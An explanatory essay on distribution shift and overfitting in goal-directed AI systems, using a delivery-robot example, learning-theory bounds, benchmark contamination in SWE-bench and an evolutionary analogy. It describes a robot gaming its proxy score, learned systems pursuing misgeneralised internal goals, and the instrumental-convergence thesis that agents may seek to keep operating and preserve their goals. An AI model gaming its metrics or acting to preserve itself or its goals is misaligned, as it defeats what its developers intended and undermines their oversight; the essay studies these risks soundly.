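# Distribution shift and overfitting in goal-directed AI systems over the long run

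## What it means for a trained or selected system to fail when conditions change

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples or from trial and error, and a biological population gets its traits from many generations of unequal survival and reproduction. Both processes keep what worked under past conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones the system meets later. Overfitting is a separate fault, in which a system improves on its training cases by fitting their accidental features and does worse on new cases as a result. Both matter a good deal for systems that pursue goals over months or years, because such systems keep acting after their conditions have changed.

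Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in one city between June and August, then sells it everywhere for use over many years. The dry summer streets of that city are the robot's training environment. The company's training procedure is an optimiser, which is a process or system that searches for options that score high on some criterion. It tries different settings of the robot's internal numbers (its parameters), scores the resulting behaviour, and keeps the changes that raise the score. Natural selection is also an optimiser, and so is a route planner that compares a thousand routes and picks the fastest.

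The company wants each parcel to reach the right person undamaged, without anyone getting hurt on the way. No instrument measures this directly, so the company scores the robot on a proxy, or measurable stand-in. The proxy is the share of parcels that leave the cargo bay within ten metres of the address before the promised hour.

### Overfitting, shift and proxy failure

Say the company recorded two hundred training runs, and on most of them a blue van happened to stand by the customer's gate. The robot may come to stop at blue vans. Its score on those runs goes up, since the van really does mark the gate in the recordings. On the next run, in the same city and the same July, the van has driven off and the robot rolls past the gate. The city hasn't changed in any relevant way and the score still measures roughly what the company wants, so this is overfitting and nothing else. The robot fails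 at generalisation, which means performing well on cases that played no part in training. (Usage varies: CeSIA's *Goal Misgeneralization*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, keeps the word for new data from a different distribution.)

Now suppose the company has a hundred thousand runs and the robot does as well on unfamiliar summer streets as on familiar ones. It has learned how far it rolls after braking, which is a real regularity on dry asphalt. In January it brakes on ice and slides into the road, and more summer data would not have helped. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives nearly the same example, a crash-prediction algorithm trained only on summer data that encounters snowy roads.

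The proxy can fail even in the original city, in August, with unlimited data. A robot that tips parcels over the fence from the pavement empties its cargo bay sooner than one that waits at the door, so it scores better. It will do this as reliably on new streets as on old ones. Krueger and colleagues use the term "specification problem" for this kind of gap between the performance metric and what the designers meant. Their example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, which can raise its accuracy by making its audience easier to predict.

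Different checks are also needed to find these faults. The company can find the problem with the blue van by testing on runs held back from the same summer. To find the problem with ice, it needs runs on ice or a good simulation of it. Evaluators will miss the problem with the fence, however many runs they use, unless they look at the parcels as well as the score.

The line between overfitting and shift is less sharp than these cases suggest. If a blue van stood at every gate in the city all summer, a system that had learned to stop at blue vans would pass every held-back run and fail only in the next city. The same habit would then rest on a regularity of the training environment instead of an accident of the sample. Whether a pattern counts as an accident depends on the range of cases the sample is supposed to represent. A company that meant it to represent summer streets in this city would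 classify the same failure differently from one that meant it to represent streets in general.

### Three ways for conditions to shift

Here x is what the robot's sensors record, and y is the right answer, for example whether it is safe to cross. The training environment fixes a joint probability P(x, y), which is how often each combination of x and y occurs. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, defines dataset shift as any change in this joint probability. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), the shift can come from a change in either factor.

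In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The robot arrives in a city with trams and sees pictures that were rare or absent in training, but the right answer to any given picture is the same as before. In **concept shift**, P(y | x) changes, so the right answer to a given input changes. If a council bans robots from pavements, a picture of an empty pavement that used to mean "go" now means "stop". The type of shift depends partly on the sensors. Visible snow changes the inputs, whereas black ice that the camera cannot tell from wet asphalt changes the right answer to a familiar input.

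*Shift Happens* notes that concept shift is the harder of the two to adapt to, because the relation between x and y has changed in an unknown way. Adapting is much easier when only the frequency of the answers changes and each answer still produces the same kinds of input. Suppose 20% of customers in the training city are out when the robot calls, and the robot gives even odds that a dark house is empty. In a new city, 40% are out. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by (0.4/0.6) ÷ (0.2/0.8), or about 2.7, which raises the probability to about 73%. The robot does not need retraining if someone knows the new frequency and empty houses look the same in both cities.

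A system can also cause distribution shift itself, which Krueger and colleagues call **auto-induced distributional shift**. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, so the distribution changes with the model. Their examples include traffic forecasts that redirect traffic, and a bank that makes a customer more likely to default by charging more because it expects a default.

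Their worked example, a biased coin, can be applied to the robot with invented numbers. The robot forecasts whether anyone will answer the door. Without its influence, people answer at 70% of houses and 30% of flats, or 1/2 ± μ with μ = 0.2. But the robot visits promising addresses at convenient hours and leaves the others until late, so a forecast of 1/2 ± θ changes the true rates to 1/2 ± (μ + εθ), with ε = 0.1. The company deploys θ = 0.2 and finds that 72% of houses answer. It retrains to θ = 0.22 and finds that 72.2% do. With further retraining, θ settles at μ/(1 − ε), about 0.222, where the forecast matches the outcome.

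Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable. Squared error is lowest at a different point, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25, where the robot forecasts a 75% answer rate for houses but only 72.5% answer. The exaggerated forecast makes the doors more predictable, which reduces error slightly more than being wrong about the rate increases it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the error function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with no flat stretches) and a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, describes the general pattern as a cycle in which developers optimise a model, its deployment shifts the distribution, and they have to optimise again, with a less than optimal model in use throughout.

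Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether training would find a strategy like the exaggerated forecast. A learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them removes the random variation of the other at the next step, which makes later errors smaller. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the present error, kept to the intended answer. They then added an outer loop that ran several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of good ones. This could produce high rates of the unintended prediction, even though the performance metric was unchanged. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment fixed the problem in the small tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Whether a system exploits its influence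 on its own data can therefore depend on a detail of the training procedure that looks harmless.

### Selection for a result and pursuit of a goal

Training selects the robot for a high score, but the robot doesn't necessarily pursue a high score or anything else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what an optimiser shaped a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible stoppers and chose one that worked, but the cap itself does no searching.

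Two robots can score equally well in the training city but work differently inside. One turns camera images directly into wheel movements. The other contains a map and an internal criterion, and searches for routes that do well by that criterion. Only the second robot is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because they define an optimiser by its internal structure rather than its outward behaviour. They group most organisms, such as plants, with the first robot and humans with the second.

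The programmers write the score, but training produces the planner's internal criterion, which is whatever happened to score well. If every parcel locker in the training city is yellow, "reach the locker" and "reach something yellow" earn identical scores. (Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example of a maze in which all the doors are red.) Once training stops, the planner's actions depend on its internal criterion and no longer on the score. If the company then moves both robots to a city with green lockers and large yellow skips, the reacting robot will probably hesitate or bump into things, while the planner may take an efficient route to a skip and deliver the parcel there.

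In reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, a robot's score makes some behaviours more probable and others less so. This may produce a system that seeks reward, but it doesn't have to. CeSIA illustrates this with a breeder who tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none has ever been given a treat.

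Researchers disagree about how much weight to give internal search. *Selection vs Control*, a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, points out that their definition excludes thermostats, plants and probably heat-seeking missiles, all of which steer towards an outcome without comparing explicit alternatives. A chess program does both, steering through one game by searching over many possible moves. The essay argues that a system which only steers could still be badly misaligned, though not through explicit scheming. This seems right for the robot, which would also end up at the skip if it homed in on yellow by simple feedback, correcting its course around each obstacle.

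There is also the opposite risk of crediting the robot with a long-term goal it may not have. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* uses "motivation" for anything that helps predict a system's choices, even a tendency to close a bracket after opening one, and warns that motivations in this sense do not add up to a coherent long-term goal. The robot's pull towards yellow might be only a motivation of this kind. Evidence that it plans across days, or finds new means when old ones stop working, would support the stronger reading that it has a long-term goal.

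### Why the long run matters

The longer a system stays in use, the more conditions it meets that were absent from its training. If each month independently carries a 2% chance of bringing such a condition, the system has roughly a one-in-five chance of meeting one in its first year and a 70% chance within five years. The 2% figure is only illustrative, but the cumulative chance rises over time for any constant monthly risk. Continued training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. As CeSIA observes, a system that learns while it works is being tested whenever it acts, with all its earlier experience as the training set.

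So far the robot has depended on what its developers foresaw, but some writers expect more capable agents to protect themselves. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals and acquiring resources. The thesis originates with Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which described these tendencies as drives that appear unless designers counteract them, and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which gave the thesis its name.

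Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that evolution and economic competition put pressure only on weaknesses that rivals are exploiting at the time, whereas a self-improving AI examining its own structure would consider every vulnerability it might have. On this view, such an AI would have a kind of foresight that natural selection lacks, so a sufficiently capable delivery robot would work out in August that winter was coming. It is uncertain whether such an agent would really foresee the change and prepare for it. Even if it did, the preparation might not protect the intended goal, because a robot whose goal is to reach yellow objects has as much reason to safeguard that goal as another robot has to safeguard the goal of delivering parcels.

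## How learning systems overfit, and why more data does not cure a change of conditions

The company that trains the delivery robot tries many versions and sells the one that does best on its recorded runs. Any training procedure does the same on a far larger scale. Choosing the best performer introduces a separate error, even when the runs are a fair sample of the city and the scoring is right.

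### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose the company has 20 versions that each fail on 10% of deliveries in the long run. It tests each version on 100 runs and picks the one with the fewest failures. The versions average 10 failures each, but by luck one might fail 7 times and another 13. If the versions fail independently, the lowest of the 20 counts averages about 5, so the company advertises a 5% failure rate for a version that fails 10% of the time. With 1,000 versions, the lowest count averages about 2, although the chosen version still fails on 10% of deliveries.

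Usually the versions do differ in quality, so the winner's score reflects both quality and luck, and only the quality carries over to new deliveries. Luck can raise the best score more when more versions are compared, and less when each version is tested on more runs.

Learning theory gives a limit on the size of this effect. Let H be the set of candidates, |H| the number of candidates, and n the number of runs. The gap is the difference between a candidate's error rate on those runs and its long-run error rate. *A framework for supervised learning* (Bloch, Davenport and Romberg, 2024), a set of university course notes, starts with a single candidate chosen before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities, then implies that the probability of a gap of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

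This result does not apply directly to the winner. The winner depends on the sample, as Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, points out, so it is not a fixed candidate. The way round this is to ask for a small gap in every candidate at once, since the winner must then have a small gap too, whichever candidate it turns out to be. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. So the probability that any candidate has a gap above ε is at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

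gap ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm for one candidate is about 3.7 and the gap is at most 0.04. For a million candidates, the logarithm is about 17.5 and the limit rises to 0.09. A millionfold increase in candidates only about doubles the limit because |H| is inside the logarithm. To halve the limit, the company needs four times as many runs.

Bloch and colleagues also show that, when the bound holds, the winner's long-run error exceeds that of the best candidate in H by at most twice this limit. With a million candidates and 1,000 runs, the difference is at most about 0.19. The bound is usually loose. For 20 versions and 100 runs it is 0.18, whereas the winner in the example was off by about 0.05.

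All this assumes that the runs are independent draws from one distribution, and that the later deliveries come from it too. With a hundred million summer runs and a million candidates, the limit is about 0.0003, but it still applies only to summer deliveries.

### A bound for new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped the assumption of a single distribution. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound for yes-or-no decisions is

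error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + distance + λ

and it holds for every rule in H, so it holds for whichever rule training selects.

The distance is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in summer and how often they disagree in winter. Suppose one rule has the robot brake three metres before every kerb, and another has it brake earlier on white ground. If they disagree in 1% of cases on summer streets and 30% in January, the distance is at least 0.29. (Ben-David and colleagues define a quantity twice this size and halve it in the bound.) The distance depends only on the inputs, so the company can estimate it from winter camera pictures without knowing the right answers. One way is to train a classifier to tell summer pictures from winter ones. If even the best classifier cannot separate them, the distance is small.

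The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single rule in H can achieve, counting its error in the old conditions plus its error in the new ones. It matters under concept shift, as with the black ice that looks like wet asphalt. Suppose the right answer flips on 20% of the pictures. The distance may still be zero, but every rule gets each of those pictures wrong in one season or the other, so λ is at least 0.2. The company can't estimate λ in August because it has no correct answers from the new conditions.

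To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint rule and h the robot's rule. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the new conditions exceeds the rate in the old conditions by at most the distance. In the old conditions, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new conditions is therefore at most its error in the old conditions, plus the distance, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors in the two conditions.

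Suppose the robot's summer error is 0.03, the distance is 0.29 and λ is 0.05, so the bound is 0.37. The company collects a hundred times as many summer runs, retrains, and gets the summer error down to 0.02. The bound falls to 0.36. More unlabelled pictures from both seasons would shrink the sampling term left out above, so the company would know the distance more precisely, but neither the distance nor λ would change.

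Even with a high bound, the robot may do well in January if training happened to settle on the rule that brakes early on white ground. More summer data can't guarantee that training will settle on that rule, because both rules do almost equally well in summer.

Training on data from the new conditions can help. Ben-David and colleagues also consider training that gives weight α to errors in the new conditions and 1 − α to errors in the old ones. The weighted error differs from the error in the new conditions by at most (1 − α) times the sum of the distance and λ. With α = ½, the 0.34 in the example becomes 0.17. But a few dozen winter runs are a small sample, and weighting them heavily makes the result depend more on chance. The best weight depends on how much data the company has from each season and how much conditions differ between seasons.

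### Very large models and double descent

The usual textbook advice for avoiding overfitting is to choose a model of moderate size, because a model with too few parameters cannot fit the real pattern and one with too many also fits the noise. The finite-sample bound seems to support this advice. Mohri interprets the base-2 logarithm of |H| as the number of bits needed to write down a candidate, and connects the bound with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

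However, the bound is useless for modern networks. A billion parameters at 16 bits each make 16 billion bits, and with a million training cases the formula limits the gap to about 74, but the gap between two error rates can never exceed 1. Yet large networks often do well on new cases. The bound counts every parameter setting that training could have reached, regardless of which ones it tends to reach.

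A toy experiment shows that a model with more parameters does not always overfit more. It fits three models to the same ten data points, each with one input and one output. The model with 4 parameters cannot pass through all ten points, but it approximates them smoothly. The model with 10 parameters has just enough to pass through every point, but it can do so only by swinging to extreme values elsewhere, so its predictions for new inputs are very poor. The model with 10,000 parameters also passes through all ten points, and its curve between them is smooth.

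An example with invented delivery times shows why this can happen. A 1.00 km trip took 10 minutes, and a 1.01 km trip took 11. A model with two parameters, a starting time and a time per kilometre, fits both trips only if the starting time is −90 minutes and the time per kilometre is 100 minutes. It then predicts 110 minutes for a 2 km trip. The second trip included a red light, so we can add a third parameter for red lights. Infinitely many settings then fit both trips exactly. The one with the smallest sum of squared parameters has a starting time of about 5 minutes, plus about 5 minutes per kilometre and 0.95 minutes for the red light. It predicts about 15 minutes for a 2 km trip without a red light, which is much more sensible.

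The extra parameter helps only because the fitting method picks small values from the many that fit. For linear models like this one, ordinary gradient descent started from zero does so on its own. As the number of parameters increases, the error on new cases typically falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called **double descent**. The size of the peak depends on the noise in the data, the regularisation and how long training lasts.

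Very large models therefore undermine the advice to stop at a moderate size, at least when the new cases resemble the old ones. They can still fail when conditions change. The prediction of 15 minutes for a 2 km trip is moderate because the method favors small numbers, and neither recorded trip was close to that length. If a river crosses the route at 1.5 km, the estimate could be badly wrong. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, enlarging H can lower the error in old conditions, and it can lower λ by adding rules that might serve both seasons. It cannot lower the distance, because the distance is a maximum over pairs of rules in H, and adding more pairs never reduces a maximum.

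### How many levels an agent needs

Until the late 2010s, researchers in reinforcement learning commonly tested agents on the same games they had trained them on, so a memorised route could be mistaken for skill. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the difference with CoinRun, a simple platform game they built for the purpose. A character must get from the left of a level to a coin at the right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is almost endless.

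The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on a new level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps. They then tested the agents on unfamiliar levels without further training, and repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a three-layer network and by a deeper one.

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
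|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost all of the levels they had trained on and about two-thirds of new ones. The three-layer network still did slightly worse on new levels after training on 16,000, many more than earlier work on transfer had used. The deeper network nearly closed this gap with 4,000. A still deeper and wider version did even better when trained on 500 levels, which suggests that extra capacity does not always make overfitting worse.

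The number of training environments needed also depends on the task. In one test using randomly generated mazes, the agent saw only a small patch around itself and needed memory. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99% of the training mazes and 87% of new ones. The gap shrank to about one percentage point only with 64,000 training mazes.

These results concern overfitting, because the training and test levels came from the same generator. An agent that solves 98% of new levels has learned to handle that generator's range of obstacles and gaps. The result doesn't establish what the agent is trying to reach. CeSIA reports that in a variant with the coin moved elsewhere, the agent ran to the right and ignored the coin.

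### Test problems that leaked into training

A test score shows how well a model handles new cases only if the cases are new to the model. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI assembled in 2024 from bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. For about a year and a half, AI companies routinely reported their models' scores on it.

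OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports the results of an audit. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorised. For some problems, each of the three models could reproduce the original human repair or specific wording from the problem description. In one case, Gemini recovered such details from little more than the problem's identification number. The models had probably seen the answers in training, because the projects are public and many developers train on public code.

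The audit also found flawed problems that lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each. It judged 59.4% of them to be materially flawed, mostly because the tests required a particular implementation or checked for features that the description had not mentioned. A programmer working only from the description would fail many of these tests, but a model that has memorized the original repair can pass, so a higher score on the hardest problems could reflect better memorization. In one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly call for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter, recalled from the project's release notes.

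The audit shows that the score could no longer be used to distinguish skill from earlier exposure to the tasks. It does not show that progress in programming was illusory, because OpenAI gives no figure for how much of any model's score came from memory. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder leaks, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that set were broken. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

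### Language models outside their training tasks

Developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. Xi, Guo and colleagues tested how far these gains carry over to other environments in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained two open models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments: an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They then tested every trained model in all five.

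Within an environment, the training carried over well. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on the easy shopping tasks, and its success rate on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Much less carried over to other environments. Averaged over the five training environments, this model gained about 41 points where it had trained and about 3 points elsewhere. The smaller model gained about 51 and 3.

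Training in one environment sometimes lowered a model's score in another. After training in the grid world, the 7-billion-parameter model's score in the shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world supplies a list of valid actions at every step and the shop does not, so the model may have come to rely on the list, although the experiment does not isolate this cause. Xi and colleagues found that transfer tended to be weaker when environments differed in the background knowledge they required and in the form of their observations and actions.

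In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement training. Accuracy rose by 2.87% in the domains the models were trained on and fell by 3.19% in other domains. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained three copies of one small model under identical settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics improved programming, and vice versa, but neither improved answers to legal, financial or medical questions. Training on those questions transferred better to mathematics and programming.

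Other results are more favourable to transfer between domains. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on algorithmic puzzles raised scores in algebra by 29.1% and in geometry by 22.3%. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained in one domain and tested in another beat the original model in nine of twelve cases. Training on mathematics raised scores in every other domain, by up to 25.9 points. The worst result was a 4.0-point drop in mathematics after training on database queries. The type of reward also seems to matter. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on open-ended conversation, scored by a learned model of human preferences, also brought large gains in reasoning and coding, while training on checkable answers helped conversation much less.

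The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new domain. Algebra and algorithmic puzzles require similar steps, whereas a shop and a grid world differ in both interface and task. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also found that reinforcement training often lowered multi-step agents' success outside the training domain. The experiments by Xi and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues used models that are small by current standards, and leading developers train on many domains at once, so the size of these losses may not carry over to the strongest systems. Training on many domains also leaves fewer unseen ones, which makes it harder to test how such systems would perform in an unfamiliar domain.

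### Remedies and their limits

The standard protection against overfitting is a **held-out test**, like the held-back summer runs that expose the blue-van habit. For one finished version tested on 1,000 such runs, the finite-sample bound limits the gap to 0.04. But if the company tests a thousand versions on those runs and keeps the best, the runs have become part of the selection and the limit rises to 0.07. Leaks like those in the SWE-bench audit are worse, because the bound then doesn't apply. Private tests reduce this danger but cost more, and even a private test becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose models.

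**Regularisation** is a penalty or constraint during training that favours simpler or less extreme solutions. The preference for small values in the delivery-time example has this effect. A common explicit form, L2 regularisation, adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the training error. Cobbe and colleagues found that it noticeably narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new levels for agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had a smaller effect. Combining L2 regularisation with two other methods did only slightly better than the best of them alone, perhaps because they address the same problem. None of these methods adds information about winter. "Brake three metres before the kerb" is a simpler rule than one that also covers ice, so a preference for simplicity may favour the rule that fails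 on ice.

With **early stopping**, the developers check the system during training on a separate validation set and stop when its error there begins to rise, even if the training error is still falling. This often prevents severe overfitting and takes little extra work, but the stopping point depends entirely on the validation set. If the runs in that set come from July, the company will stop training at the best point for July, which could be too early or too late for January.

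Varying the training conditions comes closest to addressing the shift itself. Cobbe and colleagues covered random patches of the CoinRun screen with random colours, much as robotics researchers vary their simulations to prepare a robot for the real world. This helped, but replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, or rewarding it for acting less predictably, helped more. Xi and colleagues found that training across a mixture of environments gave the best overall balance, and that training in one environment after another improved performance in the later ones with little loss in the earlier ones. Variation works by bringing some of the new conditions into training, so someone must already have thought of or met them. For example, a company is more likely to simulate ice, which it knows about, than a law that the council has not yet passed.

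The same limit applies to testing. The company could hold back a whole city, or train on June and July and test on August, and either would be a better check than holding back a random sample of the summer's runs. But the company's records up to today could be identical whether or not the council bans robots from pavements next spring. If they are, any held-out set drawn from them would give the robot the same score in either case, even though the robot would break the law every day under the ban.

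## How natural selection overfits a population to its past environment

Every environment a population lives through affects which of its members leave descendants, so natural selection has no equivalent of the data a company can hold back for testing. The population may come to fit those environments closely, but there is no test of how it will do in a different one until it encounters one.

Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, compare natural selection with learning. Genes turn one another up and down as an organism grows, much as the units of a neural network excite or inhibit one another. Watson and colleagues argue that the way selection changes these interactions is equivalent to the way simple learning rules change the connections in a network. The main terms correspond as follows.

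| Machine learning | Natural selection |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Genes, including the interactions that control development |
| Training cases | Past environments |
| Training score | Fitness in the current environment |
| Generalisation | Evolvability |
| Overfitting | A closer fit to past environments, with less useful variation for new ones |

**Evolvability** is a population's capacity to produce useful variation when its environment changes. It corresponds to generalisation because a population adapts to new conditions through its offspring. Suppose two populations of a wading bird are equally fit until the water rises and they need longer legs. In one, a single mutation lengthens both legs, and the muscles and nerves grow to match, so the population can adapt in one step. In the other, every part has its own gene, so a mutation that lengthens a bone is useless without another that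 lengthens the muscle.

### Benefits that have not yet arrived

It is hard to see how selection could produce evolvability, because selection depends on differences in survival and reproduction that have already occurred, and a future benefit cannot affect those. Suppose half the plants in a meadow can tolerate salt, the soil contains no salt, and the tolerant plants produce 1% fewer seeds than the others. After 500 generations, fewer than 1% of the plants can tolerate salt. If the sea then floods the meadow, salt tolerance becomes useful, but too late to change how many seeds earlier plants left.

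Salt tolerance could spread if the sea flooded the meadow every few generations, because it would then have been useful many times. Selection between whole populations could also favour the more adaptable ones, but only after environmental changes had killed off the others. Watson and colleagues give the conventional view that selection cannot prepare a population for an environment it has never experienced. They add that, without selection at a higher level, evolved changes in development seem as likely to obstruct later adaptation as to help it.

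Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, propose that natural selection can prepare a population for new environments without foresight. A learning system has no access to the future either, but it can do well on new cases that share regularities with old ones. Similarly, if new environments share regularities with past ones, selection in the past environments may happen to produce a population that can adapt to the new ones. But selection may also fit accidental features of the past environments along with their regularities. Kouvaris and colleagues used a computer simulation to find out when each outcome occurs.

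### A simulated gene network

Each simulated organism has a starting pattern of gene activity and a network of interactions between genes. The interactions turn the starting pattern into an adult, which resembles an insect with four parts, such as front wings and antennae. Four traits encode each part, and each part has two useful states, such as present or absent. Kouvaris and colleagues built a family of eight target forms from these parts. They used three for selection and kept the other five to test what the network had learned.

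At any time, one of the three forms is the target. If P is the adult's list of N traits and S is the target's, the benefit is

b = ½(1 + P·S/N)

where P·S adds 1 for every trait that matches and subtracts 1 for every trait that doesn't, assuming that each trait is fully on or off. An adult with 12 of its 16 traits right therefore has a benefit of 0.75. The simulation introduces small mutations and keeps those that raise fitness under the current target. After a fixed number of generations it switches to another of the three targets.

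Kouvaris and colleagues tested what an evolved network could produce by freezing its interactions, giving it 5,000 random starting patterns and counting how often each adult form developed. A network that had generalised perfectly would produce all eight forms equally often. The result depended on how often the target changed during the simulation's 24 million generations.

| Generations between changes | Forms the evolved network produced |
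|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise form that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three new forms |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

When the target changed very quickly, the network settled on the most common state of each part across the three targets. When the target changed very slowly, the network became so specialized to the early targets that it could not produce the later ones. An intermediate rate worked best, but no rate gave a network that produced all eight forms.

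Kouvaris and colleagues then fixed the interval at 20,000 generations and ran the simulation through the three targets 150 times. They measured how much the adults a network produced differed from the three past targets (the training error) and from all eight forms (the test error). Both errors fell at first. Later the training error kept falling while the test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

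The three targets contain accidental patterns that can cause this. Any two body parts can be present or absent in four combinations, and three targets can show at most three of them. If front wings never occurred without antennae in the three targets, an interaction that ties wings to antennae makes all three easier to produce. But it makes a winged form without antennae harder to produce, and that form may be the target in some later environment. This tie is like the delivery robot's habit of stopping at blue vans.

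### Remedies in the simulation

Kouvaris and colleagues tried biological counterparts of the standard remedies for overfitting. First they added random noise to the target in each generation, like small fluctuations in a population's environment. At the best noise level, the test error fell to a minimum of 0.34, where zero would be a perfect match. The noise slowed overfitting but did not prevent it, and the test error eventually rose again.

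They then added a fitness penalty for the strength of the interactions, since an organism must use resources to make the proteins that regulate its genes. Fitness became b − λc, where c is the penalty and λ sets its weight. With L2 regularisation, where c was the average squared strength of the interactions, the test error fell about as far as it had with noise and then stayed there. With L1 regularisation, where c was the average strength without squaring, the test error fell to zero. The network then produced all eight forms, including one that networks that evolved with noise or L2 regularisation could not produce.

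The two costs differ in their effect on weak interactions. Under the squared cost, reducing an interaction's strength from 1.0 to 0.9 saves 0.19 units, but reducing it from 0.1 to zero saves only 0.01, so there is little pressure to remove a weak interaction completely. Without squaring, both reductions save 0.1, and accidental interactions between body parts, which tended to be weak, disappeared. Interactions within a part stayed strong because they were useful under every target.

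This suggests an answer to the puzzle about future benefits. An organism with fewer interactions saves resources immediately, so selection can favour it in the current environment, and its descendants' wider range of forms is a side effect.

Kouvaris and colleagues also marked the point on their error curves where early stopping would end selection. They found that stopping there had a similar effect on the test error to adding noise or applying the squared cost. They do not suggest that evolution has a mechanism for stopping early, and a population has no way to measure its test error.

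A further test froze the interactions again and let only the starting patterns evolve towards each of the eight forms, with 1,000 runs per form. The networks that had evolved under the unsquared cost adapted considerably faster than the others. Generalisation therefore led to faster adaptation in this model, as the comparison with evolvability implies.

However, the remedies worked only at suitable strengths. The unsquared cost gave perfect results at λ = 0.22, but at 0.4 it overwhelmed the benefit and the network retained nothing useful from its past. Kouvaris and colleagues also built the eight forms from independent parts, which suits a method that removes ties between parts. Every new form recombined familiar parts, so this sort of generalisation would not help a population that needed a kind of wing absent from all three targets. The simulation shows that short-sighted selection can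 produce evolvability under some conditions, but not how often real populations meet them.

### What bacteria lost in a constant environment

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks where glucose was the only food the original strain could use. Each day his team moves a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where it multiplies for between six and seven generations. According to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*, ten of the populations have reached 80,000 generations, and the other two are slightly behind because of past contamination.

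After 20,000 generations, the bacteria were about 70% fitter than their ancestor in the glucose flasks, but they did worse in some other conditions. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, reports that all the populations grew less well above 40°C and below 20°C. *Increased susceptibility to repeated freeze-thaw cycles in Escherichia coli following long-term evolution* reports that they also became more vulnerable to freezing and thawing.

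Biologists have two main explanations for such losses. One is a trade-off, in which a mutation that helps the bacteria use glucose makes them worse at something else. The other is that mutations accumulate in genes the bacteria no longer need. A mutation that breaks an unused gene does no harm in the flask, so selection doesn't remove it.

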